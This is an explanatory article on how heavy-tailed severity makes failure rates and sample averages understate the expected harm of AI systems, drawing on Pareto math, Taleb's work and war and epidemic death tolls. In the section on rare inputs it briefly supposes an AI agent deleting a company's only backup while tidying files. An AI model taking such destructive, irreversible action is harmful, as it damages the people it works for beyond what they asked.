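# Why average error rates understate expected harm when severity is heavy-tailed

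## Error rates, expected harm and heavy tails

An error rate measures how often a system fails. Expected harm measures how much damage the system does on average, so it also depends on how bad the failures are. A system that fails less often than another can therefore have higher expected harm. This happens most easily when the severity of failures is heavy-tailed, which means, roughly, that most failures are minor while a very few cause much of the total harm. The problem is an old one in insurance and finance, and it matters for artificial intelligence because researchers and developers mostly test the safety of AI systems by counting failures.

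### Failure rates

To obtain a failure rate, a tester runs the system on a set of test cases, marks each case 1 if the system did something that counts as a failure and 0 if it did not, and averages the marks. Twelve failures in 1,000 cases make a failure rate of 1.2%. "Error rate" and "harm rate" are other names for the same quantity. When the test cases are attempts to make the system produce harmful output, researchers speak of an attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and 66 of them used this measure. Pass/fail proportions are also the main or only measure in 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

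The average of the cases that a tester observed is the sample mean. The average over the whole distribution behind those cases is the true mean. A tester has the first and wants the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test of a language model as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions, and then works out how far the sample mean is likely to lie from the population's mean. For marks of 0 and 1, the typical distance (the standard error) is

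√(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the observed rate and n the number of questions.

Because every mark is 0 or 1, one more failure among n cases can move the average by only 1/n. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, the standard error is at most 1/(2√n) for any system. With 10,000 independent cases, that is half a percentage point. For a system with an observed failure rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 of a percentage point, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

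The method assumes that answers are independent. Some tests ask several questions about the same passage, and those answers tend to be right or wrong together. On one such reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. An analyst can allow for this by working with groups of questions. The method also requires the scores to have finite variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Scores of zero and one always meet this condition, but harm measured in dollars or lives may not.

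### Expected harm

Severity is the size of the harm, given that a failure has occurred. It needs a unit, such as dollars lost or people injured, and some baseline. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take the harm to a person to be, roughly, the gap between how well off the person ends up and a default level of well-being. Expected harm is the long-run average harm per use:

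expected harm per use = p × E[S | failure].

Here p is the probability of failure, S is severity, and E[S | failure] is the mean severity of a failure. Multiplying p × E[S | failure] by the number of uses gives the total expected harm. If a system fails in 2% of uses and a failure costs $50 on average, the expected harm is $1 per use, or $1 million over a million uses. Doubling the mean cost of a failure increases expected harm as much as doubling the failure rate.

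Some recent work on AI safety uses this formula or a variant of it. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models give out dangerous knowledge, reports the rate at which models comply with harmful requests, the severity of the answers when they do, and the expected harm. Its severity score has four components capped at 25 points each, so the score cannot keep rising with the size of the harm. For each way someone might misuse an AI system, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the expected harm of a success. It then adds up the results and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

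Other researchers grade failures without putting a number on the harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a training method for OpenAI's models, sorts unsafe responses into four levels from negligible to high. The levels combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. This makes them useful for comparing models but hard to use in the formula, which has a separate term for the probability of harm.

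Expected harm also leaves out how harm is distributed among people. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The expected harm is identical, but most people judge the two policies very differently. Anyone who cares about fairness therefore needs more information than expected harm provides. This limitation does not favor the failure rate, which ignores both the size of the harm and its distribution among people.

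Failure rates are enough to compare systems when every failure causes about the same harm, because expected harm is then the rate times a constant. They are also enough when severity varies between failures but its mean is the same in each system. Failure rates can mislead when mean severities differ, and the problem is worst when the failures that determine the mean are too rare to appear in a test.

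### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

Averages describe human height well. The tallest and shortest adult men on record were 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The same ratio for the populations of American towns and cities is at least 150,000, since New York has 8 million people and one town has 52. Measuring one more person hardly changes an estimate of average height, but leaving New York off a list of towns gives a badly wrong idea of how many people live in them.

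*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the same contrast with a thought experiment. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that both are about 2.05 metres tall. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely explanation is that one person has nearly all of it, and it is unlikely that each has $18 million. A large total wealth usually comes from one person, whereas a large total height comes from many people who are each a bit above average.

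Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x), the probability that a quantity X exceeds a value x, falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, writes this as the condition that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Many writers use "fat-tailed" as a synonym, though Taleb keeps that term for the more extreme cases.

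The standard example is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. With a smallest possible value of 1, it has the tail

P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1.

The number α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Each doubling of x divides the tail probability by 2^α, however large x is. With α = 1.1 the divisor is about 2.1, so values above 2,000 are nearly half as common as values above 1,000. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, by contrast, each added unit divides the tail probability by about 2.7, so values above 1,000 are practically impossible.

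The mean follows from a short calculation. The density is α·x^(−α−1). Multiplying it by x and integrating from 1 to infinity gives

E[X] = α/(α − 1), provided that α > 1.

For α ≤ 1 the integral diverges and the mean is infinite. The same calculation with x² in place of x diverges for α ≤ 2, so the variance is infinite there. (Newman writes the exponent of the density as α, so his α is the tail index plus 1 and his thresholds are 2 for the mean and 3 for the variance.) Real harms are finite, and so is the average of any real set of losses. Newman explains that when the model's mean is infinite, this average can vary enormously from one sample to the next, so one sample's average is a poor guide to another's.

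| Tail index α | Median | Mean | Variance | Share of values above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | infinite | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | infinite | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | infinite | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite | 1% |

The median, the value that half of all cases exceed, hardly changes down the table, while the mean goes from 1.5 to infinity. Someone who looked only at ordinary cases would struggle to tell these distributions apart. Heavy-tailed distributions are not all Pareto distributions. The lognormal, whose logarithm follows the bell curve, is heavy-tailed by the definition above and always has a finite mean and variance. Newman warns that several very skewed quantities, including the sizes of wildfires, do not follow a pure power law. The Pareto distribution is the usual choice for worked examples because one number controls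 its tail and the calculations are easy.

### Two models compared

Suppose two hypothetical AI models do the same job. Model A fails in 1% of uses, and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. Model B fails in 0.1% of uses, and the harm from each failure follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, a minimum of 1 unit and a mean of 1.1/0.1 = 11 units.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
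| Median severity of a failure | 1 | 1.9 |
| Mean severity of a failure | 1 | 11 |
| Expected harm per use | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Expected failures in a million uses | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm in a million uses | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Model B fails one-tenth as often as Model A, but its expected harm is 10% higher. A tester who read a handful of Model B's failures would probably still think it was safer, because half of them cause less than 1.9 units of harm and about 93% cause less than the mean of 11.

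The missing harm is in the far tail. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, values above x contribute a share x^(−(α−1)) of the mean, a result Newman derives for the concentration of wealth. With α = 1.1 and x = 1,000, the share is 50%. Half of Model B's expected harm therefore comes from failures with a severity above 1,000 units. Only one failure in 2,000 is that severe, so at Model B's failure rate, one occurs about once in two million uses.

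A tester who ran Model B on 10,000 cases would expect to see ten failures. The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution is roughly n^(1/α), the level that one draw in n exceeds on average, so the most severe of the ten failures would be about 8 units. The unseen share of the mean, the part of the true mean that comes from values larger than the largest one expected in the sample, is 81% here. The test would give a roughly correct failure rate but would usually include little of the harm, and the average severity stabilizes far more slowly than the rate as the tester adds cases.

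The comparison also depends on the exact value of α. At α = 1.2, the mean severity is 6 and Model B is clearly the better choice, with an expected harm of 0.006 per use. At α = 1.05, the mean is 21 and Model B is about twice as harmful as Model A. The break-even point is α ≈ 1.11. Model B's failure rate is 0.1% in every case, so measuring that rate more precisely cannot show which model does less harm. Ten failures are also too few to estimate α precisely, since the standard error would be about 0.35 by Newman's formula.

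Under a power law, multiplying the probability of passing a disaster threshold by the harm at that threshold understates the expected harm from disasters. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows that the true figure is larger by the factor α/(α − 1), however high the threshold. When tails are thin and the threshold is high, the estimate is nearly exact because events that pass the threshold usually pass it by little. For Model B the factor is 11, so counting each failure as the minimum of 1 unit would put the model's expected harm at 0.001 per use instead of 0.011. Raising the threshold to 100 units does not help, since failures above 100 units cause 1,100 units of harm on average. Disasters under such a distribution have no typical size, and Taleb likens the estimate to health insurance that pays one fixed sum to anybody who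 is "very ill", whatever the illness.

### Rare inputs and extreme severity

The "long tail" that engineers often talk about is the set of unusual situations a system will meet after release. It concerns how often inputs occur, whereas a heavy tail of severity concerns how much harm failures do. A request in an obscure dialect may produce a garbled answer that harms nobody, while a routine instruction to tidy up some files may lead an AI agent to delete a company's only backup. Yu and colleagues propose a correction for frequency: multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the share was 4.9% for hateful or toxic content and 2.2% for self-harm. Weighted by how common the requests are, the figures become about 7 and 1 per 100,000 queries. This is a better estimate of p, but it does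 not measure how much harm a bad answer about self-harm does compared with a hateful one. Adding unusual inputs to a test also improves the estimate of how often the system fails, but the severity of those failures still has to be measured separately. Heavy tails do not require large deviations to become more common. Taleb points out that fattening the tails of a bell curve leaves more cases close to the average, with fewer moderate deviations and a few far larger ones.

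## How the average of heavy-tailed losses behaves as data accumulate

A tester would expect about ten failures from 10,000 uses of Model B, and those failures leave out about 81% of its mean severity. As the tester runs more cases, the average severity moves towards the true mean of 11 units. The speed depends on the tail index, and at α = 1.1 the average moves too slowly to help anyone with a realistic testing budget.

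### Averages with finite variance

The law of large numbers is the usual reason for trusting an average. As a tester adds independent draws from one distribution, the sample mean approaches the true mean, provided the true mean is finite. A finite variance speeds this up, but Taleb points out that the law does not require one. The law therefore applies to Model B, whose severity has a finite mean and an infinite variance, but it does not specify how many draws are enough.

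By the central limit theorem, when the variance is finite and n is large, the sample mean approximately follows a bell curve around the true mean. Its standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single draw (the square root of the variance). Suppose the cost of a failure follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $50, so that its standard deviation is also $50. The average of 100 failures then has a standard error of $5, and the average of 10,000 failures has a standard error of 50 cents, so making the estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as much data.

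For well-behaved distributions, sample means approximately follow a bell curve even when the samples are not very large. Salazar (2020), in *Central Limit Theorem in Action*, a blog post that works through Taleb's book, simulated 3,000 samples at each of nine sizes between 2 and 10,000 and compared their means with the bell curve. The match was close with five draws per sample for a uniform distribution and with about 20 for an exponential distribution.

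### Infinite variance

When α is 2 or less, σ is infinite, so the formula σ/√n cannot be used. The average still converges if α is above 1, but its rate of convergence has to be calculated another way.

Take n draws from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α between 1 and 2. As in the test of Model B, the largest is typically about n^(1/α). The draws below that level have a finite variance, which grows with the cut-off K in proportion to K^(2−α). The random variation in the sum of n such draws is therefore about √(n·K^(2−α)), and setting K = n^(1/α) turns this into n^(1/α) again. In other words, the typical error of the whole sum is about as large as its biggest single term. Dividing by n gives the typical error of the average:

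n^(1/α)/n = n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

The mathematician Paul Lévy gave this a rigorous basis with the generalized central limit theorem, which Taleb uses throughout his book. If we subtract the expected total from the sum of n draws and divide by a multiple of n^(1/α), the result approaches a fixed distribution, as in the ordinary theorem. This distribution is called "stable" because the sum of independent copies has the same shape. It is lopsided for losses, which have a heavy tail on one side only. The bell curve is the special case α = 2.

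To make the error ten times smaller, a tester must multiply the data by f = 10^(α/(α−1)), the solution of f^(1 − 1/α) = 10. The table shows the rate, this factor, and a comparison from Taleb's book. The comparison gives the number of draws from a one-sided stable distribution needed for an average as precise as that of 30 draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same scale.

| Tail index α | Typical error shrinks like | Data needed for ten times the precision | Draws needed to match 30 normal draws (Taleb) |
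|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | n^(−0.50) | 100 times | 30 |
| 1.75 | n^(−0.43) | 215 times | 79 |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times | 737 |
| 1.375 | n^(−0.27) | 4,600 times | 8,632 |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.20) | 100,000 times | 1.88 million |
| 1.125 | n^(−0.11) | 10^9 times | 1.86 × 10^14 |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | 10^11 times | not given |

At α = 1.75, a larger test can overcome the problem. Below about 1.3, no practical test is large enough. To estimate Model B's average severity ten times as precisely as ten failures allow, a tester would need 10^12 failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that takes 10^15 uses, or roughly 125,000 for every person on Earth. The failure rate itself follows the ordinary rule, so a test of a million uses would estimate it to within a few percent of its value.

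On a chart, the running average of thin-tailed losses wobbles and then settles. With α near 1, it can look settled for a long time and then jump. Suppose a developer has recorded 1,000 failures with an average severity of 5 units, and the next failure has a severity of 10,000. The average rises from 5 to about 15. If the next 1,000 failures average 5 again, it falls only to about 10. Just before the jump, an analyst looking at the chart would have had good reason to think the average had converged.

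### Infinite mean and the St. Petersburg game

For α of 1 or less, the true mean is infinite, so the average has no finite value to converge to. Mathematicians have studied this case for about 300 years through the St. Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli made famous. In the version used in *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Berkes, 2016), Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays Paul 2^k dollars if the first heads comes on toss k, which happens with probability 2^(−k). Half of all games pay $2 and a quarter pay $4.

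Each possible payoff adds 2^k × 2^(−k) = 1 dollar to the expected value, and there are infinitely many of them, so the expected value is infinite. The paradox is that few people would pay much to play once. The game has a tail index of 1 because each doubling of the payoff halves the probability of reaching it.

Kern and Wedrich (2013), in *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game*, explain that the usual law of large numbers cannot supply a fair entry fee because the expected payoff is infinite. William Feller took the first step towards a satisfactory solution by letting the fee depend on the number of games. He proved that a player's total winnings from n games, divided by n·log2(n), approach 1 in probability, so for large n a ratio far from 1 is very unlikely. The average payoff per game is therefore about log2(n): $10 after a thousand games, $20 after a million and $30 after a billion.

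The logarithm comes from the same cut-off argument as before. In n games, Paul is unlikely to see payoffs far above n dollars. About log2(n) different payoffs lie below that level, and each contributes one dollar to the average. As he plays more games, larger payoffs become likely to appear, so the average keeps rising.

*Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (2015) extends Feller's result from fair coins to biased ones, provided that the payoff grows from toss to toss at exactly the rate at which its probability falls. *"The Gibbon of Math History". Who Invented the St. Petersburg Paradox?* (2014) describes a related result that Aleksandr Khinchin reached in 1925. He showed that, for any δ > 0 and with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the average winnings stay between (log n)^(1−δ) and (log n)^(1+δ) for all n beyond some point. His bounds are looser than Feller's, but they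 hold for all n beyond that point at once, whereas Feller's theorem concerns one large n at a time.

Even the log2(n) trend is a poor guide to any particular run of games. After 1,024 games, the typical average is around $10, but there is about a 22% chance that at least one game paid $8,192 or more, which alone adds at least $8 to the average. Kern and Wedrich also note that Feller's theorem does not settle whether the fee favors Peter or Paul.

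Failures whose severity has a tail index of 1 behave in the same way. If severity follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a minimum of 1 unit, the average of n failures is typically about ln(n), the natural logarithm. A developer with 1,000 recorded failures would report an average severity of about 7 units, and a developer with a million failures of the same system would report about 14, even though both calculated correctly. For α below 1, the average grows faster, roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.8, 10,000 times as many failures produce an average about ten times as high. Actual harm has an upper limit, so its mean is finite, but the average can keep rising like this as long as that limit is far above anything in the data.

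### The unseen share of the mean

The convergence rate describes the size of the typical error. The unseen share of the mean shows where the error comes from. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the part of the mean that comes from values above K is the integral of x times the density from K to infinity:

∫ x·α·x^(−α−1) dx = (α/(α − 1))·K^(1−α).

Dividing by the full mean, α/(α − 1), leaves the share K^(1−α). Putting the typical largest draw, n^(1/α), in place of K gives

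unseen share ≈ n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

The average of heavy-tailed losses converges slowly because the very large losses that would correct it are rare.

| Tail index α | Unseen share after 10 failures | After 1,000 failures | After 1,000,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 32% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 53% | 28% |

For an exponential distribution, the missing share of the mean is 0.8% after 1,000 recorded failures and 0.0015% after a million. For a heavy-tailed distribution with α = 1.1, it is still more than a quarter after a million failures and falls to 10% only after 10^11.

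After n failures, the chance that the next one is the worst so far is 1/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Taleb makes the related point that the probability lying beyond the largest value in a sample does not depend on how heavy the tail is. The tail does affect how far a new record exceeds the old one. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a value that passes a threshold exceeds it by 1 on average. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, such a value is on average 11 times the threshold.

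In a test of 10,000 uses, Model B's worst failure typically has a severity of 8.1 units. One in ten of its failures is worse than that, and the average severity of those failures is 11 × 8.1, or about 89 units. They contribute about 8.9 units to the mean severity of 11, and the other nine-tenths of failures contribute only 2.1.

The largest value in a sample varies by chance, so the unseen share varies from one test to another. Averaging over the possible values of the largest of ten failures gives 77% instead of 81%, so the simpler formula is close enough for most purposes. The formula assumes that severity follows a Pareto distribution all the way down to its minimum. If only the far tail follows a power law, calculating the share requires the actual shape of the rest of the distribution.

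### Why most testers see too little harm

The sample mean is unbiased in the technical sense, because its expected value equals the true mean. This holds whenever the true mean is finite, however heavy the tail and however few the draws. If many testers each examined ten failures of Model B and pooled their results, the pooled average would approach the true mean of 11.

Sample averages can be correct on average even when almost no single sample gives a figure near the true mean. Suppose a failure costs $1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $10,000 in the remaining case, so the mean cost is about $11. Suppose also that many testers each examine 100 failures. About 90.5% of them find no expensive failure and report an average of exactly $1. About 9% find one and report about $101, and the remaining 0.5% or so find two or more and report at least $200. These reports average about $11, but no tester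 can report a figure between $1 and about $101. About nine in ten testers underestimate the mean by a factor of 11, and the rest overestimate it by a factor of at least nine.

Pareto losses follow the same pattern with less abrupt steps. For 1 < α < 2 and large n, the one-sided stable distribution implies that the proportion of sample means below the true mean is close to 1/α. That is 67% at α = 1.5, 83% at α = 1.2 and 91% at α = 1.1. More data does not lower the proportion below 1/α. At α = 1.1, it is 93% with a single failure and still about 91% with a billion. Extra data then only reduces how far the typical tester's average falls below the true mean.

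In *How to not get fooled by the "Empirical Distribution"*, Salazar (2020) simulated how far sample means fall from the true mean. For each of two sample sizes, he drew 100,000 samples from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 and a true mean of 6.

| | Samples of 100 draws | Samples of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile of the sample means | 3.34 | 4.16 |
| Median | 3.99 | 4.64 |
| 75th percentile | 5.12 | 5.42 |
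| Largest sample mean | 21,870 | 189,817 |
| Average of all 100,000 sample means | 5.74 | 7.66 |

The median tester with 100 failures would report two-thirds of the true mean of 6. With 1,000 failures, the figure rises to 77%, and three testers in four are still below 6. The bottom row shows the few above it. Of the 7.66 in the right-hand column, 1.9 comes from one sample out of 100,000. Without that sample, the average would have been about 5.8. Even 100 million draws in total were too few for the average of the averages to settle on 6.

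Taleb calls the observed mean "biased under fat-tailed distributions", which is true of the typical sample but not of the mean's expected value. Multiplying every result by a constant could remove a consistent bias, but here a constant large enough to correct the typical tester's result would make the rare very high results even more wrong.

A test of Model B that produces exactly ten failures has a 35% chance of including none worse than 8.1 units. In tests where that happens, severity averages about 2.3 units, which at a failure rate of 0.1% gives an estimated expected harm of 0.0023 per use. The true figure is 0.011 for Model B and 0.01 for Model A. A tester with this result would conclude that Model B does less than a quarter of Model A's harm, when it actually does 10% more.

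To report an average of 11 or more, the tester needs ten failures that add up to at least 110 units. One failure of 101 units is enough, since the other nine cause at least 1 unit each, and a test has about a 6% chance of including one that severe. Other combinations make a total of at least 110 slightly more likely. About one test in 200 includes a failure above 1,000 units. A tester who found one would report an expected harm above 0.1 per use, making Model B seem at least ten times as harmful as Model A. Both the common result and the rare one would mislead a reader, because the two models' expected harms are nearly equal.

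### Very large but finite variance

Some readers may take comfort from the possibility that severity has a finite variance, in which case the central limit theorem applies. It does apply, but the standard error σ/√n can still be enormous because σ is. The lognormal distribution is the natural example. Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of severity. (Most textbooks call it σ.) Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, gives the formulas for the mean and variance, and from these it follows that

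- mean/median = e^(s²/2);
- failures needed for a standard error of 10% of the mean = 100 × (e^(s²) − 1).

The unseen share is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z − s, where z is the level that such a variable exceeds with probability 1/n.

| s | Mean divided by median | Failures needed for a 10% standard error | Unseen share after 10 failures | Unseen share after 1,000 failures |
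|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 172 | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 5,360 | 76% | 14% |
| 3 | 90 | 810,000 | 96% | 46% |

With s = 3 and a median failure cost of $100, about two-thirds of failures cost between $5 and $2,000, a wide but plausible range for a product with many kinds of user. The mean, however, is $9,000, and half of it comes from the roughly one in 740 failures that cost more than $810,000. In a sample of ten failures, the most expensive would typically cost about $4,700, which is less than the mean.

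A system that fails in 0.1% of uses would produce 810,000 failures in 810 million uses. Those 810,000 failures are far fewer than the 10^11 that the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 would need for an unseen share of 10%. But after ten failures, the lognormal with s = 3 is worse, with an unseen share of 96% against 81% for the Pareto. After 1,000 failures, the two are about equally bad. Knowing whether the variance is finite helps predict what happens after an extremely long test, but helps little with a test of ordinary length.

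Salazar's simulations of the central limit theorem include this kind of distribution. With s = 1, the sample means slowly became symmetric. Their skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a bell curve, fell from 2.70 with two draws per sample to 0.43 with 100 and 0.11 with 10,000. With s = 2, the skewness was 32 at 1,000 draws and 0.78 at 10,000. The second figure is too low, since the formula in Taleb's paper gives a true skewness of 4.1 at 10,000 draws. The simulation's 3,000 sample means were too few to include enough of the extreme ones, so the skewness estimate had the same problem as the averages.

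A Pareto distribution with α = 2.1 barely has a finite variance. Salazar rescaled its sample means so that their variance should be exactly 1 at every sample size, but he measured variances of 0.20 with two draws per sample, 0.33 with 100, 0.63 with 1,000 and 0.82 with 10,000. This happens because a variance is an average of squares, and squaring a Pareto variable halves its tail index. The squares have a tail index of 1.05, so their tail is heavier than that of severity in Model B. After 10,000 draws, the unseen share of the mean square is still about 64%. An analyst who estimates σ from the data to calculate a standard error will therefore usually get too small a value, and the usual confidence intervals will be too narrow.

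### Taleb's kappa

The tail index describes only the far tail, and for a lognormal distribution it does not exist. To compare distributions at the sample sizes that people actually have, Taleb proposes a number that he calls kappa (κ). Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n draws, meaning the average distance between the sum and its expected value. This quantity is finite whenever the mean is, so it also works where the variance is infinite. For a normal distribution, M(n) grows like √n. In the worst case it grows like n, and averaging does nothing to reduce the error. Kappa places a distribution between these extremes. Over the range from 1 to n draws, it is the number that satisfies

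M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ)).

A normal distribution has κ = 0, and κ = 1 means that more data does not make the average more accurate. For a stable distribution, κ = 2 − α, which reproduces the rate n^(−(1 − 1/α)) for the error of the average.

Taleb treats a kappa above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is highly unreliable. The table gives some of his kappa values for the range from 1 to 100 draws. The last column, which follows from the definition of kappa, compares the typical error of an average of 100 draws with that of a single draw.

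| Distribution | κ from 1 to 100 draws | Error of an average of 100, relative to one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 10% |
| Student's t, α = 3 (symmetric) | 0.159 | 12% |
| Pareto, α = 4 | 0.211 | 13% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.281 | 15% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.449 | 19% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.631 | 29% |
| Pareto, α = 1.25 | 0.771 | 42% |

All the Pareto distributions here are above Taleb's warning level, but the loss of precision is modest at α = 3 and α = 4, where the variance is finite. An average of 100 draws has about one and a half times the relative error that a normal distribution would give at α = 3, and more than four times at α = 1.25. The tail index alone does not determine kappa. Student's t and the Pareto distribution with α = 3 have the same index but quite different kappas, because the Pareto distribution has all of its tail on one side and no bell-shaped center to dampen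 the variation. The lognormal is close to normal when s is small, and its kappa approaches 1 as s grows.

The sample sizes that Taleb derives from kappa need more caution than the kappa values themselves. He states that matching the precision of 30 normal observations takes 120 observations from a Student's t distribution with α = 3, and 543 from a Pareto distribution with α = 3. Those numbers come from an approximation that does not agree with the definition. His own exact formula for Student's t gives 44 observations, and his kappa values for the Pareto distribution imply fewer than 100. He repeats the larger figures in his 2020 book. The error does not affect the earlier comparison for stable distributions, which follows from the exact scaling rule.

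Kappa is a property of a distribution, so calculating it for the severity of an AI system's failures requires knowing the shape of the tail. Ten failures are too few to show that shape.

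## Whether real harms are heavy-tailed, and what an upper limit on harm changes

Model B's tail index of 1.1 is an assumption, and the problem with average severity matters in practice only if real harms have similarly heavy tails. Wars and epidemics are a good test because historians have estimated their death tolls over many centuries. Most researchers who fit a power law to these tolls find a tail index below 1, a heavier tail than Model B's. The record of harms from AI systems is much shorter and poorer.

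### Wars

In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson argued that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Their battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated the exponent of the density at 1.53 ± 0.07. Subtracting 1 gives a tail index of 0.53, which is below 1, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers. The Second World War adds about 175,000 deaths to the average of the 95 wars, which is 22 times the median.

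Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much wider record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. It includes civil wars and mass killings by governments such as Stalin's. They report ξ, the inverse of the tail index α. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties, ξ is 1.50, so α is 0.67. When they scaled every toll to the world population of 2015, α was 0.63.

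Many of these tolls are rough guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore redrew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimate, and ξ barely changed. They also resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, and ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of the samples. Errors in single tolls have little effect on the estimate because a tail index depends on how sizes are spread over several orders of magnitude.

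The main dispute about this evidence is whether war has declined since 1945, as Steven Pinker and others argue. Clauset simulated histories in which the rules that generate wars never change, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003. He estimates that the quiet would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck. Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar view, since conflicts with more than 5 million casualties occurred about 93 years apart on average. A real decline is still possible, though Clauset thinks the data rule out a dramatic one. A few years of mild AI incidents could also be luck, and there is far less data to test that.

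Since 1946, civil wars have averaged about 21,000 battle deaths and interstate wars about 93,000, even though civil wars last longer. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly death counts to explain the difference. From one year to the next, a tenfold increase in deaths was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. Models without this kind of escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones. In civil wars, however, fighting that killed more than about 500 people in a year tended to ease the following year, which limited the size of the largest ones.

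The comparison with interstate wars is less certain. Only 18 interstate wars in the yearly data lasted more than a year, too few for a separate estimate, so the contrast depends partly on the model. Still, the result suggests checking in other fields whether a bad event can keep multiplying or tends to die out.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the early months of COVID-19. The average death toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. They fitted a power-law tail to the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people and found ξ = 1.62, a tail index of 0.62.

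The standard error of that ξ is 0.52, so an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which corresponds to tail indices from 1.7 down to 0.4. The estimate favors an infinite mean, but 25 epidemics are too few to exclude a finite one. Cirillo and Taleb also varied every toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and ξ stayed above 1. This check addresses errors in the recorded tolls, but not the small number of epidemics.

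Álvaro Corral disputed the conclusion in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, to the same 72 tolls, and it described them well. One of the original arguments for an infinite mean was that the largest toll remained a big fraction of the total as epidemics accumulated, whereas with a finite mean this fraction would eventually shrink to zero. Corral drew 72 artificial tolls from his lognormal, and the fraction behaved almost exactly as it does in the real record. The lognormal's fraction would eventually shrink, but 72 epidemics are too few to show it.

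He also found that the power law fitted as well as the lognormal for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once he included smaller epidemics. The fitted tail index also rose as he raised the death toll at which the fit started, as it would if the data were lognormal.

This dispute matters less for estimates of expected harm than it may seem, because the mean is hard to estimate even under Corral's lognormal. The standard deviation of the logarithm in that distribution is 3.58, larger than in any of the lognormal examples above. By the lognormal formulas, it would take about 37 million epidemics to get a standard error of 10% of the mean.

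### How far the pattern extends

| Harm | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in interstate wars (Clauset) | 95 wars, 1823–2003; fitted to the 51 largest | α = 0.53 |
| Casualties in armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015; fitted to the 331 largest | α = 0.67 |
| Deaths in epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 72 epidemics, 429 BC–2020; fitted to the 25 largest | α = 0.62 |
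| The same epidemics (Corral) | all 72 | lognormal, s = 3.58 |

These are extreme cases. Cirillo and Taleb know of only two other kinds of harm as erratic as epidemics: war casualties and operational losses, the money that firms lose through fraud, mistakes and failed systems. They give no tail index for operational losses. They say deaths from car accidents, heart attacks and falls from ladders are thin-tailed. Unlike an infection, one fall from a ladder does not cause others.

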